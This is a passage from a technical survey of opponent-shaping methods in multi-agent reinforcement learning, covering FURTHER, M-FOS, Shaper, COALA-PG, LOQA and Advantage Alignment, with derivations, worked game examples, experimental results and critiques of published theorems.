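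Shcherbinin and colleagues tested the corrections in Stag Hunt, where two players earn most if both hunt a stag, but hunting a hare is safer for each. Ordinary gradients reached the cooperative equilibrium from 27.0% of 441 starting points on a grid, and the full update reached it from 42.6%. Testing each correction alone showed that the gain came from the peer-learning correction. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, methods with the peer-learning correction reached cooperation in 32 to 37% of runs, compared with 8% for ordinary gradients and for the own-learning correction alone. Results with neural-network policies were noisier.

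They also prove that the peer-learning correction enlarges the region around an equilibrium from which policies are guaranteed to converge, provided that the correction is small and pulls policies towards the equilibrium when they are near it. Checking this condition requires knowing the equilibrium in advance. Because the correction shifts the points where learning settles, they use it early and then fade it out. If the agents are close enough to a stable equilibrium by then, and stay close, ordinary gradients take them to it. In Stag Hunt, fading out the correction made little difference. Agents cooperated in 42.5% of runs when it was faded out and in 41.25% when it stayed on.

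### From a finite chain to the long run

*Influencing Long-Term Behavior in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Riemer and colleagues, 2022) removed the limit on the chain's length. Its method, FURTHER, is based on a model called the active Markov game, in which every agent may update its policy after every action, using a rule that depends only on its current parameters and latest experience. The environment's state and the co-players' parameters therefore form one larger state. The agent's actions change the co-players' experience and so affect how this larger state develops.

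The objective is the average reward per step over an unlimited time:

$$\rho^i=\lim_{T\to\infty}\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac1T\sum_{t=0}^{T}r^i_t\Big].$$

A temporary sacrifice does not affect this average, however long it lasts. The average depends on the pattern the agents' learning settles into. The theory covers both fixed policies and a repeating cycle of $k$ policies.

Kim and colleagues prove three results. The first concerns the long-run pattern that learning settles into, which generally depends on where the agents start. In their example, an agent plays the repeated prisoner's dilemma against a Q-learner. If the Q-learner never explores, some of its initial estimates lock the agent into an average reward of -2, the reward for mutual defection. If the Q-learner explores, the agent can achieve the same average reward from every start.

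According to the proposition, the long-run pattern is unique if the environment can move between any two of its states and noise that fades over time lets the policies move between any two of their values. The proof has a small gap, because two processes that can each reach all their states may not reach every combination of them. For example, if a state and a policy both alternate between two values at every step, half of the combinations never occur. In this example, all the combinations can occur if the noise sometimes leaves the policy unchanged.

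The second result is a Bellman equation, which relates the value of the present situation to the value of the next. Let $v^i(s,\theta^{-i})$ be the total amount by which agent $i$'s future rewards exceed the long-run average, starting from state $s$ with co-players at $\theta^{-i}$. The value of a joint action is then

$$q^i(s,\theta^{-i},a)=\mathbb{E}\big[r^i-\rho^i+v^i(s',\theta'^{-i})\big],$$

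where $s'$ is the next state and $\theta'^{-i}$ are the co-players' parameters after their next update. The third result is a policy gradient theorem. For agents that settle on fixed policies it reads

$$\nabla\rho^i=\sum_{s,\theta^{-i}}\mu(s,\theta^{-i})\sum_a\nabla\pi^i(a^i\mid s;\theta^i)\,\pi^{-i}(a^{-i}\mid s;\theta^{-i})\,q^i(s,\theta^{-i},a),$$

where $\mu$ is the long-run frequency of each combination of state and co-player parameters. For cycles, one averages over the $k$ phases. This is the single-agent theorem with the co-players' parameters added to the state. There is no peer-learning term, because $q^i$ already includes the value of what the co-players learn next. The agent therefore does not have to differentiate through their updates, which removes the second derivatives.

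FURTHER's theorem also has no own-learning term, unlike Meta-MAPG's. FURTHER assumes that agent $i$'s policy stays fixed while the co-players learn, because accounting for changes in that policy over an unlimited time would take too much computation.

### Active equilibria

Kim and colleagues define an active equilibrium as a state in which no agent can raise its long-run average reward by changing its starting policy or its learning rule. A Nash equilibrium is the special case in which no agent's policy changes.

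Kim, Riemer and colleagues (2022), in *Game-Theoretical Perspectives on Active Equilibria*, compared the two concepts in three small games. In the prisoner's dilemma, agents whose learning rule is to copy the other's last move cooperate throughout. In Bach or Stravinsky, two players want to attend the same concert but prefer different ones, so one receives 2 and the other 1 if they go together, and both receive 0 if they go separately. Agents whose learning rules make them alternate between the concerts average 1.5 each, while the Nash equilibrium in which both randomise gives each only 2/3. In the third game, the better of two joint actions changes at every step. Agents that switch with it earn 2 per step, while fixed policies average 1.5. (The paper prints 2/3 for the fixed policies, which does not match its payoff table.)

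The design of this comparison favours active equilibria, because a learning rule that responds to the previous round works like a memory-one policy, while the Nash equilibria in the comparison use policies without memory. The cooperative result also relies on agents that cannot count rounds, since an agent that knew which round was final would defect in it. An active equilibrium can still be a bad outcome. Two agents that always defect and never update are in one, because neither can gain by changing alone.

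### Testing the long-run objective

The practical version of FURTHER works without access to the co-players' parameters. Each agent trains a network to summarise its co-players' current strategies from their observed actions and to predict how those strategies will change. A variant of actor-critic learning then maximises the long-run average reward. The main comparison methods were LILI, which also predicts how co-players change but maximises a discounted return, and MASAC, which does not model co-players' learning. Each experiment had 20 runs.

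In Bach or Stravinsky, the co-player was a Q-learner that initially preferred the agent's less favoured concert. The FURTHER agent kept going to its own favourite, received nothing until the Q-learner switched, and then earned 2 per step. LILI often earned only 1. Kim and colleagues attribute this to discounting, which makes LILI short-sighted. But with their setting of $\gamma=0.99$, waiting still gives a higher discounted return than settling for 1 if the co-player switches within 68 steps, and this Q-learner had a high learning rate and may well have switched sooner. They also report that LILI's value estimates became unstable as $\gamma$ approached 1, which may explain more of the gap.

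When each method played against a copy of itself in a game with one good and one poor equilibrium, FURTHER consistently reached the good one, while the other methods sometimes reached the poor one. In matching pennies, it earned more than LILI and MASAC over time. In RoboSumo, where each agent saw only part of its opponent's state, it won 60.6% of matches against LILI and 63.9% against MASAC. A version that summarised nearby agents by their average action also beat the corresponding version of LILI in battles of 25 against 25.

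All these experiments assumed that the co-players settle on fixed policies rather than cycling. None included Meta-MAPG, so they do not show how much an agent loses when it ignores its own future learning.

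## Other agents' learning as part of the environment: from M-FOS to COALA-PG, 2022–2025

Like FURTHER, other methods from 2022 onwards treat the co-players' parameters as part of the state, but they apply this idea to whole episodes. If the co-players learn by fixed rules, the agent faces an ordinary decision process that lasts many episodes, with their parameters as a hidden part of the state. The single-agent policy gradient theorem then applies, and the agent multiplies the scores of its own actions by the rewards that follow, including those received after the co-players update.

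In the $xy$ game, suppose agent 1 chooses $x=1$ or $x=-1$ in each round, and agent 2 follows its own gradient with a step of 0.5, which changes $y$ to $y-0.5x$. When $y=0$, agent 1 gets 0 in that round whichever it chooses. But choosing 1 moves $y$ to -0.5, and choosing -1 in the next round gives agent 1 0.5 and returns $y$ to 0. By repeating these two moves, agent 1 averages 0.25 per round forever, although its payoff at the game's equilibrium is 0. It could find this pattern by trial and error without knowing agent 2's payoffs or learning rule.

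This approach needs a lot of experience, because each trial now covers a co-player's whole course of learning. It also requires co-players to have fixed learning rules. If a co-player is learning to shape the agent too, the problem is non-stationary even over this longer timescale.

### M-FOS: choosing a policy for each episode

*Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (2022) introduced M-FOS, a method of this kind. M-FOS defines a meta-game in which each step is an episode of the original game. The state consists of both players' policies, the agent's action is its policy for the next episode, and its reward is the return from that episode. A neural network called the meta-policy chooses the action. The researchers trained it with PPO and with a genetic algorithm, which tests many mutated copies of a network and keeps the best.

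*Analysing the Sample Complexity of Opponent Shaping* (2024) distinguishes two versions of the state. In small matrix games, the meta-policy reads both players' policies and outputs the agent's next policy, which is only five numbers in the prisoner's dilemma. In larger games, it reads a record of past play instead. Neither version needs the co-player's learning rule.

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation paid -1 per round and mutual defection -2. Each match lasted 100 updates:

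| Co-player | M-FOS's reward | Co-player's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Naive learner | -0.51 | -2.14 |
| LOLA | -0.73 | -2.09 |
| Meta-learned starting policy | -0.67 | -1.86 |
| M-FOS | -1.01 | -1.01 |

The naive learner earned less than the -2 it could have guaranteed itself by always defecting. M-FOS first played tit-for-tat until the naive learner had become cooperative. It then alternated between plain defection and a policy that still rewarded cooperation a little. The naive learner moved only one gradient step at a time, so it never caught up with these switches. Lee and colleagues reproduced the result in 2026, with rewards of about -0.47 for M-FOS and -2.17 for the naive learner.

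M-FOS's win over LOLA depends on the training method. The table gives the better of the two methods for each pairing, which here was the genetic algorithm. With PPO, M-FOS earned -1.03 and LOLA -1.02, which is ordinary cooperation. M-FOS could also practise against LOLA many times while LOLA's rule stayed the same. Foerster and colleagues had warned that such an adversary might exploit LOLA.

In the Chicken game, two drivers head towards each other, and each loses 100 if neither swerves. The game favours whoever commits first to going straight. LOLA tends to go straight after a single update, so it beat M-FOS 0.87 to -0.94. When M-FOS could also learn its opening policy, it won 0.5 to -1.5. Two LOLA agents playing each other crashed so often that they averaged about -86.

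Two M-FOS agents that train together from scratch are independent learners in the meta-game, so their learning is unstable and depends heavily on the starting point. The researchers therefore first trained each agent only against naive learners, then gradually replaced these with the other M-FOS agent. The pair ended up playing something close to tit-for-tat. Meulemans and colleagues later explained why this schedule works.

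### Extortion

M-FOS also faced a co-player that always found its best reply to M-FOS's next policy. Against this co-player, M-FOS learned a policy close to extortion, which William Press and Freeman Dyson had discovered mathematically in 2012. An extortion policy makes cooperation the co-player's best reply but gives the player using it the larger share of the gains.

The payoffs of 1, -1, 2 and 0 make this easy to see. Suppose the agent cooperates with probability $a$ after the co-player cooperates, and never cooperates after the co-player defects. If the co-player cooperates in a fraction $q$ of rounds, the agent cooperates in a fraction $aq$. Over a long game, the average rewards per round are

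$$\text{agent: }2q-aq=(2-a)\,q,\qquad \text{co-player: }2aq-q=(2a-1)\,q.$$

If $a=1$, the policy is tit-for-tat and both players earn $q$. If $a=0.75$, the agent earns $1.25q$ and the co-player earns $0.5q$. The co-player still does best by always cooperating ($q=1$), which earns it 0.5 instead of the 0 it would get by never cooperating. The agent then earns 1.25, more than the 1 it would get from mutual cooperation.

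The agent's share grows as $a$ falls towards 0.5, but the co-player's incentive, $2a-1$, shrinks towards zero, so a naive learner takes longer to learn to cooperate. An agent that maximises its total reward over the co-player's learning therefore has to balance its share against how quickly the co-player learns.

### Shaper: one policy with a long memory

In larger games, M-FOS needs both a meta-policy and a policy that plays the game. Khan, Willi and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games*, merged the two into one recurrent network called Shaper. Its memory carries over between episodes and resets only when the agent meets a new co-player. This lets the agent reciprocate within an episode and track the co-player's learning across episodes.

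Khan and colleagues tested Shaper's memory across episodes by having a co-player in the prisoner's dilemma stop learning after two episodes. Shaper switched to exploiting the frozen policy and earned -0.8 per round, compared with -1.25 for a version whose memory was reset between episodes. In matching pennies with two-round episodes, Shaper earned 0.5 and the reset version earned 0. With 100-round episodes both earned 0.5, because a single episode was then long enough to reveal the co-player's current policy.

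Shaper was trained with evolution strategies, which add random noise to all the parameters, measure the total reward over a co-player's course of learning, and shift the parameters towards the changes that earned more reward. This removes the need to work out which action earned which reward.

In the hardest game, "IPD in the Matrix", agents walk around a grid collecting "cooperate" and "defect" coins, and the mix they hold sets their probability of cooperating when they meet. The average rewards per episode were:

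| Agent | Agent's reward | Naive learner's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Shaper | 22.44 | 21.49 |
| M-FOS, evolution strategies | 15.49 | 23.88 |
| M-FOS, PPO | 7.42 | 7.28 |
| Another naive learner | 5.56 | 5.56 |

Shaper picked up most of the defect coins early, which left mainly cooperate coins for the naive learner. Both players earned far more than two naive learners did.

Khan and colleagues also found problems with the Coin Game, which many papers on opponent shaping use. An agent without memory scored slightly higher than Shaper (5.44 against 4.63), because positions on the grid often reveal what the players have just done. A skilled agent could also take every coin before a new co-player had learned to move, which prevents the co-player from learning rather than shaping how it learns. A high score in the Coin Game is therefore weak evidence of shaping.

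### The COALA-PG theorem

Learners usually play a batch of games in parallel and average over them before updating, so an action in one game affects the co-player's policy in all later games. But each copy of the agent's memory records only its own game. Khan and colleagues averaged the memories across the batch, which sped up learning for M-FOS in the prisoner's dilemma but made no significant difference elsewhere. Meulemans and colleagues instead derived the correct gradient, which they call COALA-PG (co-agent learning-aware policy gradients).

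Suppose a naive learner plays $B$ games in parallel, updates after each episode, and does this for $M$ episodes. Number the steps $l=1,2,\dots$ across all the episodes. The agent's policy $\pi^i(a_l^b\mid h_l^b;\theta^i)$ depends on the full history $h_l^b$ of game $b$, including earlier episodes, and all $B$ games use the same parameters. The objective is the total reward averaged over the games:

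$$\bar J=\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac1B\sum_{b=1}^B\sum_l r_l^b\Big].$$

Treat the whole batch as one environment. Its hidden state contains the state of every game and the co-player's parameters, and its transitions include the co-player's updates. As with Meta-MAPG's sampled learners, an update computed from sampled games does not itself contain $\theta^i$, so it disappears on differentiation along with the rest of the environment. Only the scores of the agent's own actions remain, and each one multiplies the rewards that come after it:

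$$\nabla\bar J=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_b\sum_l\nabla\log\pi^i(a_l^b\mid h_l^b;\theta^i)\;\frac1B\sum_{b'}\sum_{k\ge l}r_k^{b'}\Big].$$

The games can influence one another only through the co-player's update at the end of an episode. Until then, the rewards in the other games do not depend on $a_l^b$, so their products with its score average to zero. Let $e(l)$ be the last step of the episode that contains step $l$. Dropping those products gives the COALA-PG theorem:

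$$\nabla\bar J=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_b\sum_l\nabla\log\pi^i(a_l^b\mid h_l^b;\theta^i)\Big(\frac1B\sum_{k=l}^{e(l)}r_k^b+\frac1B\sum_{b'}\sum_{k>e(l)}r_k^{b'}\Big)\Big].$$

An action's credit is the remaining return of its own game in the current episode, divided by $B$, plus the returns from later episodes, averaged over all $B$ games. The gradient sums these terms over the batch. If it averaged them instead, the influence on the co-player would vanish from the gradient in large batches, because each action accounts for only about $1/B$ of the co-player's update.

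The theorem therefore has no peer-learning term and needs no access to the co-player's parameters, rewards or learning rule. However, in a batch of 16 parallel ten-round games, 160 actions per episode receive credit for the same later rewards. This creates the same noise problem as in a team with one shared reward, with parallel games in place of teammates. Meulemans and colleagues reduced the noise with learned value estimates and by averaging over 128 co-players per training step.

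### Why M-FOS is biased

Suppose the batch has two games. After an action in the first game, the rest of that episode yields 4, and the later episodes yield 10 in the first game and 6 in the second. The action's signal depends on the credit rule:

| Credit rule | Current episode | Later episodes | Signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| COALA-PG | 4/2 = 2 | (10 + 6)/2 = 8 | 10 |
| M-FOS | 4 | (10 + 6)/2 = 8 | 12 |
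| Each game alone | 4 | 10 | 14 |

The last rule then averages over the two games instead of summing, which reduces its 14 to 7. M-FOS doesn't divide the current episode's return by $B$, so it gives that return too much weight.

The error can reverse the direction of learning. Suppose the batch has 16 games, and cooperating once lowers the agent's return by 1 in that game but shifts the co-player's update in a way that raises the agent's return by 0.1 in each of the 16 later games. The agent's average return changes by $-1/16+0.1=+0.0375$, so cooperating is worthwhile. M-FOS computes $-1+0.1=-0.9$, and crediting each game alone gives $(-1+0.1)/16\approx-0.056$, so both rules train the agent to stop cooperating. In this example, the M-FOS signal is 16 times the signal from crediting each game alone, so the two have the same bias. This fits an experiment by Meulemans and colleagues in which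 the two rules performed identically against naive learners.

The M-FOS paper does not specify how the method treats the batch, so Meulemans and colleagues reconstructed the rule from its published code. The bias affects only the policy gradient version, which the M-FOS paper used in the Coin Game. The genetic algorithm assigns no credit to individual actions, and the matrix games used exact returns. The bias may partly explain why M-FOS did much worse with PPO than with evolution strategies in Khan and colleagues' experiment, although evolution strategies also tend to work better on long episodes.

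### LOLA as a special case

LOLA's gradient follows from COALA-PG under two assumptions. The agent's policy must use only the history of the current episode, and the naive learner must start from the co-player's current parameters $\theta^{-i}$. The agent's policy is then the same in every episode, so the total reward splits into a sum of ordinary returns, and the COALA-PG gradient equals

$$\frac{d}{d\theta^i}\sum_{m=0}^{M}\mathbb{E}\Big[J^i\Big(\theta^i,\;\theta^{-i}+\sum_{q=1}^m\Delta_q\theta^{-i}\Big)\Big],$$

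where $\Delta_q\theta^{-i}$ is the naive learner's $q$-th update. The total derivative includes the effect of $\theta^i$ on those updates, as in LOLA.

Two differences remain between LOLA with DiCE and COALA-PG. LOLA with DiCE assumes that the co-player takes exact gradient steps, whereas in COALA-PG the co-player learns from sampled games. LOLA also counts only the return after the last update, whereas COALA-PG includes the returns along the way, which can change the sign of the gradient. In the $xy$ game at $(2,\,1.5)$ with a step of 0.5, the slope of agent 1's payoff is 1.5 before the co-player's update and -0.5 after it, so the slope of the sum is +1. An agent that counts both payoffs therefore raises $x$, while one that counts only the later payoff lowers it.

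COALA-PG measures an agent's influence on its co-player by trial and error, whereas LOLA computes it by differentiating a model of the co-player's learning. Meulemans and colleagues note that LOLA's approach provides more detailed information if the model is accurate, but that this detail can be harmful if the model is inaccurate.

### From extortion to cooperation

Meulemans and colleagues studied why two learning-aware agents would cooperate, which a theorem about shaping naive learners does not explain. They used the repeated prisoner's dilemma with memory-one policies and exact gradients.

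A learning-aware agent that trained only against naive learners learned to extort them, even when it started by always defecting. The resulting policies closely matched Press and Dyson's formula. When two such agents then trained against each other, their extortion policies became cooperative.

The earlier condition for naive learners explains this change: an agent's own gradient favours cooperation whenever $2\gamma(a-b)>1$, where $a$ and $b$ are the co-player's probabilities of cooperating after cooperation and after defection. An extortion policy with $a=0.75$ and $b=0$ meets this condition for any $\gamma$ above 2/3. When two extorters play each other, they soon stop cooperating, because each returns only some of the other's cooperation. But each earns more by cooperating more, so both learn to do so, unlike two untrained agents.

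The same gradient also raises $b$, which weakens reciprocity. Naive learners in the training group counteract this, because an agent that forgives their defections teaches them to defect. Meulemans and colleagues found that groups containing both naive and learning-aware agents learned to cooperate robustly, while groups of only learning-aware agents stayed in mutual defection. In their set-up, learning-aware agents do not update during the episodes they play together, so without naive learners they have no learning to influence and follow ordinary gradients.

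In a mixed group, mutual defection is no longer an equilibrium, because an agent gains by sometimes rewarding a naive learner for cooperating. Tit-for-tat is not an equilibrium either, because an agent can teach naive learners faster with a slightly different policy. Agents that started from tit-for-tat moved away from it but still cooperated fully with each other.

This also explains why LOLA agents cooperate, and why M-FOS agents were first trained to extort and then paired with each other. A LOLA agent models a naive learner that starts from the other LOLA agent's policy. If it looks only a few updates ahead, the simulated learner still resembles the other agent, so the LOLA agent has both an incentive to shape the learner and an incentive to cooperate with an extorter. After many simulated updates, the resemblance fades and only the incentive to extort remains.

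Meulemans and colleagues tested this by having LOLA agents look between 1 and 20 updates ahead. The agents cooperated at short look-aheads, but their rewards fell at long ones. A new naive learner trained against one of the 20-step agents ended up cooperating on unfair terms, so the 20-step agents had not simply learned to defect. Mixing the agent's ordinary gradient back into the update improved results for long look-aheads. At 20 steps, the ordinary gradient made up 60% of the mixture.

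### Tests with long-memory policies

The remaining experiments estimated gradients from sampled games instead of computing them exactly, and gave each agent a recurrent network that retains information from earlier episodes. In the prisoner's dilemma, each co-player played 16 parallel games for 20 episodes of ten rounds, and each method had five training runs.

Against only naive learners, agents trained with COALA-PG earned considerably more than the other learning-aware agents. The COALA-PG agents seldom defected in the early episodes and exploited the naive learner's cooperation towards the end, while agents trained with the M-FOS rule defected from the beginning. In these tests the M-FOS rule used the same single network as COALA-PG, so the difference came from the credit rule.

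In mixed groups, three quarters of the co-players were naive learners, and the agents had to infer from play which type they faced. COALA-PG agents extorted the naive learners and cooperated with each other, as did LOLA agents. Agents trained with the M-FOS rule ended up defecting against each other. Without the naive learners, the COALA-PG agents also failed to cooperate. When one agent trained with COALA-PG and another with the M-FOS rule, alongside naive learners, they averaged 0.850 and 0.853 per round, close to the reward of 1 for mutual cooperation.

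CleanUp-lite tests cooperation that takes several actions. Two players share a 4-by-5 grid with a river on one side and an orchard on the other. A player earns a reward of 1 for each apple it picks. The river keeps getting dirty, and no apples grow when it has three or more patches of dirt. Each player would rather pick apples while the other cleans. A player can also "zap" the other, which freezes it for five steps.

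COALA-PG agents taught naive learners to zap less and do more of the cleaning. The naive learners still earned more on average than they did against agents trained with the other methods, because the river was cleaner and more apples grew. COALA-PG agents trained in a mixed group shared the cleaning more fairly with each other, zapped less and earned more than agents trained with the other methods.

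### What limits the explanation

All these games have two players, and the largest is a grid of 20 cells. In a larger group, each agent has less influence on what any one co-player learns. Meulemans and colleagues left larger scales and other environments to future work.

The method also separates fast learners from slow ones. Naive learners update after every episode, while learning-aware agents update only after a co-player's whole course of learning. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), several of whom also wrote the COALA-PG paper, identify this strict division as a limitation in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*. They report cooperation without the division, among agents that adapt to each other within a single episode.

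The separation is easy to arrange in simulation, where a designer can restart a co-player's learning, but an agent that meets real rivals cannot restart their learning. The published settings for the prisoner's dilemma add up to 384,000 courses of learning and about 1.2 billion rounds. The cooperative result also depends on the mix of co-players during training, which no single self-interested agent controls.

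### The tournament of November 2026

Lee and colleagues included their own reconstruction of COALA-PG, trained only to shape naive learners, in their prisoner's dilemma tournament. It averaged 1.54 per round, the lowest of the nine entrants. Mutual cooperation paid 3 and mutual defection 1. M-FOS and Shaper had also trained only against naive learners, so the three make a useful comparison:

| Method | Against a naive learner | The naive learner's reward | Against M-FOS | Against Shaper |
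|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-FOS | 3.88 | 1.08 | – | 1.42 |
| Shaper | 3.53 | 1.57 | 1.35 | – |
| COALA-PG, reconstructed | 2.02 | 1.93 | 1.18 | 1.36 |

When agents trained with these different methods played each other, they scored little more than the mutual defection payoff, as expected from extorters that have not trained together. Lee and colleagues also trained a pair of M-FOS agents with the gradual schedule, which averaged 2.99. This supports the idea that extortion can lead to cooperation, though M-FOS has access to its co-player's policy in this game.

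The low score is weak evidence against COALA-PG itself. In the original shaping test, the reconstruction had scored about 1.4 per round against naive learners, more than the 1 per round from mutual cooperation, so it had learned extortion. But it had trained on 20 episodes of ten rounds, while the tournament had 50 episodes of 20 rounds and a naive learner that took exact gradient steps rather than learning from sampled games. Shaper had trained in the tournament's format. The table therefore suggests that the reconstruction's extortion did not carry over to an unfamiliar learner and a longer match.

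The failure to reproduce the mixed-group result matters more. Lee and colleagues tried to train the reconstruction in a mixed group, as Meulemans and colleagues had done, but it cooperated far less than the published version. A second attempt with the original number of optimisation steps also failed. No code for COALA-PG is public, so the reconstruction may lack some detail that the paper omits, or the cooperation may be sensitive to the settings. The tournament can't show which explanation is right, because it included only the version trained for shaping.

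## Value estimates, varied co-players and learned update rules, 2024–2026

COALA-PG avoids differentiating a co-player's updates, but each of its training samples covers a co-player's whole course of learning. From 2024 onwards, other researchers looked for less demanding ways to influence co-players. LOQA and Advantage Alignment assume that co-players favour actions with high value for themselves. Weis and colleagues train ordinary learners against many random strategies, and Lee and colleagues train a network to produce the agent's updates.

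### Co-players that follow their action values

LOQA, short for Learning with Opponent Q-Learning Awareness, assumes that the co-player's action probabilities rise with its action values:

$$\hat\pi^2(a^2\mid s)=\frac{e^{\beta Q^2(s,a^2)}}{\sum_u e^{\beta Q^2(s,u)}}.$$

Here $Q^2(s,a^2)$ is the co-player's expected return from action $a^2$, averaged over the agent's simultaneous move, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the co-player favors actions with higher expected returns. LOQA fixes $\beta$ at 1, so a co-player cooperates 73% of the time when its expected return is 1 higher for cooperating than for defecting. These values depend on how the agent will respond. If the agent defects more often after the co-player defects, defecting becomes less valuable to the co-player, which then defects less.

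LOLA models one small gradient step from the co-player's current parameters. LOQA instead treats the co-player as if it had already adjusted to its action values. The agent can therefore differentiate the co-player's policy with respect to its own parameters:

$$\nabla J^1=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^tA^1_t\Big(\nabla\log\pi^1(a^1_t\mid s_t)+\nabla\log\hat\pi^2(a^2_t\mid s_t)\Big)\Big].$$

$A^1_t$ is agent 1's advantage for the joint action at step $t$. The first term is the ordinary policy gradient and the second is the shaping term. LOQA estimates $Q^2$ with the return from the sampled episode and differentiates this estimate with DiCE. This takes only first derivatives, so it needs about as much computation as REINFORCE.

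*LOQA* tested the method in the Coin Game on a 3-by-3 grid. LOQA agents earned about 0.3 per step with each other, compared with 0.35 for full cooperation, and lost 0.05 per step against an agent that always defects. POLA lost 0.03 against the same agent but took 8 hours to train, compared with 2 for LOQA. All three LOQA runs reached a demanding standard for both cooperation and resistance to exploitation on grids up to 6 by 6, as did two of the three on a 7-by-7 grid. No POLA or M-FOS run reached it on grids larger than 3 by 3.

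### Deriving the modified advantage

*Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) reduced LOQA's shaping term to a product of advantages. The logarithm of $\hat\pi^2$ is $\beta Q^2(s_t,a^2_t)$ minus a normalising term that depends only on the state. Agent 1's advantage averages zero in every state, so the normalising term, like a baseline, contributes nothing to the average gradient.

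The remaining step is to find how agent 1's parameters change $Q^2$. This is the joint policy theorem applied to the co-player's return. Counting only the agent's later actions,

$$\nabla Q^2(s_t,a^2_t)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k>t}\gamma^{k-t}A^2_k\,\nabla\log\pi^1(a^1_k\mid s_k)\Big].$$

Substituting this into the shaping term pairs each of the agent's advantages with every later action. Grouping the terms by the later action gives

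$$\nabla J^1=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\Big(A^1_t+\beta\,A^2_t\sum_{k<t}A^1_k\Big)\nabla\log\pi^1(a^1_t\mid s_t)\Big].$$

The bracketed term is the modified advantage, which is the agent's own advantage plus the product of the co-player's present advantage and the sum of the agent's past advantages. The agent becomes more likely to take actions that help the co-player if the interaction has gone well for the agent so far, and actions that hurt the co-player if it has gone badly. The formula contains no derivative of the co-player's policy, and PPO can use the modified advantage directly.

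The published formula, $\beta\gamma\sum_{k<t}\gamma^{t-k}A^1_k$, has extra discount factors because of indexing errors in the derivation. In experiments, Duque and colleagues instead used the undiscounted sum divided by $1+t$ because it worked better. The derivation also leaves out the effect of the agent's action on the co-player within the same step.

### A two-step example

The two-move example used earlier for LOLA shows the rule at work. The co-player moves first, the agent replies one round later, and cooperating costs a player 1 and gives the other 2. All probabilities are 0.5. If the co-player cooperates, the agent's first advantage is $2-1=1$, and if the co-player defects it is $0-1=-1$. The agent's reply gives the co-player an advantage of 1 or -1 and the agent itself an advantage of -0.5 for cooperating or 0.5 for defecting. With $\beta=1$:

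| Co-player's move | Agent's reply | Agent's past advantage | Co-player's advantage | Agent's own advantage | Modified advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | Cooperate | 1 | 1 | -0.5 | 0.5 |
| Cooperate | Defect | 1 | -1 | 0.5 | -0.5 |
| Defect | Cooperate | -1 | 1 | -0.5 | -1.5 |
| Defect | Defect | -1 | -1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

The agent learns to cooperate after cooperation and to defect after defection. If $\beta$ were below 0.5, its own loss from cooperating would outweigh the shaping term and it would learn to defect in both cases. With $\gamma=0.96$, the slopes are $+0.48$ for the probability of cooperating after cooperation and $-1.44$ for the probability of cooperating after defection. LOLA with a step of 0.25 gave the same slopes because in both models the co-player's probability of cooperating rises by 0.25 for each unit increase in the value of cooperation relative to defection.

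Here the agent does not act in the first round, so its past advantage depends only on what the co-player did. In most games it also depends on the agent's own action. If both players move in the first round, each cooperating or defecting with equal probability, the agent's advantage is 0.5 after mutual cooperation and 1.5 after it defects against a cooperator. The derivation requires the average over the agent's own action, which is 1 in both cases, but the algorithm uses the single sampled value. This gives the agent a stronger incentive to be kind after exploiting its co-player than after cooperating with it.

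### Two theorems that need qualification

Duque and colleagues present a theorem that LOLA implicitly performs Advantage Alignment. Their proof holds the co-player's step fixed while differentiating, so it produces the anticipation term, which the published LOLA rule drops, and does not cover the shaping term. The theorem also assumes that the gradients of the co-player's log-probabilities form an orthonormal basis, which is impossible because in each state those gradients, weighted by the action probabilities, sum to zero. The two-step example supports a connection between the methods, but not the general theorem.

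"Advantage Alignment Algorithms" also claims that its method leaves every Nash equilibrium unchanged, whereas LOLA's shaping term moves the players of the tandem game away from theirs. The paper's argument is that every action an agent uses at an equilibrium has zero advantage, so the product of advantages that the method adds is also zero. This holds when the agents do not randomise. If they do, an action's advantage is zero only when averaged over the co-player's actions, but the method uses the advantage of each joint action, which may not be zero.

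The concert game introduced earlier is a counterexample. Suppose two players repeatedly play its randomised equilibrium. After a round in which they meet, agent 1's past advantage is positive, so the added term pushes agent 1 towards the co-player's preferred concert. An agent that can remember the previous round therefore moves away from the equilibrium. Even where the claim holds, it applies to permanent mutual defection as well as tit-for-tat.

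### Coins, apples and negotiations

In the Coin Game, agents trained with Advantage Alignment did about as well as LOQA agents after 30 minutes of training. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, they learned something close to tit-for-tat. These tests paired policies that had stopped learning, so they show that the policies reciprocate but not how the agents would influence a co-player that is still learning.

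The methods differed more clearly in a negotiation game where two agents simultaneously claim shares of items worth 5 to one of them and 1 to the other. PPO agents claimed as much as they could of every item and earned little. PPO agents trained on the sum of both rewards cooperated with each other but kept cooperating when an ordinary PPO agent exploited them. Agents trained with Advantage Alignment cooperated with each other and resisted an agent that always claimed everything. Training was unstable, so Duque and colleagues evaluated the best version from each run instead of the last.

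Advantage Alignment needs the co-player's rewards because it trains a second critic to estimate the co-player's advantage. In the negotiation game, Duque and colleagues made the normally private item values public so that Advantage Alignment would not have information that PPO lacked.

The largest test was Commons Harvest, in which seven agents pick apples from six bushes. Apples regrow only if other apples remain nearby, so greedy picking destroys a bush. In the evaluation, five copies of the trained agent played with two greedy agents. Advantage Alignment scored 1.63 on a normalised scale in the best of its ten training runs, and the next best methods scored 0.94.

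The weight $\beta$ determined what the agents learned. At 0.5, most runs learned to eat as fast as possible. At 1, agents guarded their own bushes, zapped intruders and ate with moderate restraint, and these agents won the evaluation. At 2, agents followed fixed routes and left part of every bush uneaten, which gave the highest group return. But they did poorly in the evaluation because greedy agents could exploit them.

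### A climate-investment game

Duque, Ciuca and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping*, applied the rule to InvestESG, a simulation of companies and investors under climate risk. By default, five companies decide each year what share of their capital to spend on reducing emissions, and three investors decide which companies to fund. The probability of each type of damaging event, such as extreme heat, in year $t$ is

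$$P_t=P_0+\frac{\mu t}{1+\alpha\lambda U_t},$$

where $U_t$ is everything the companies have spent on mitigation so far, $\mu$ and $\lambda$ are calibrated constants, and $\alpha$ is a scaling factor that Duque and colleagues added. A company pays the whole cost of its mitigation, but every company benefits from the lower risk.

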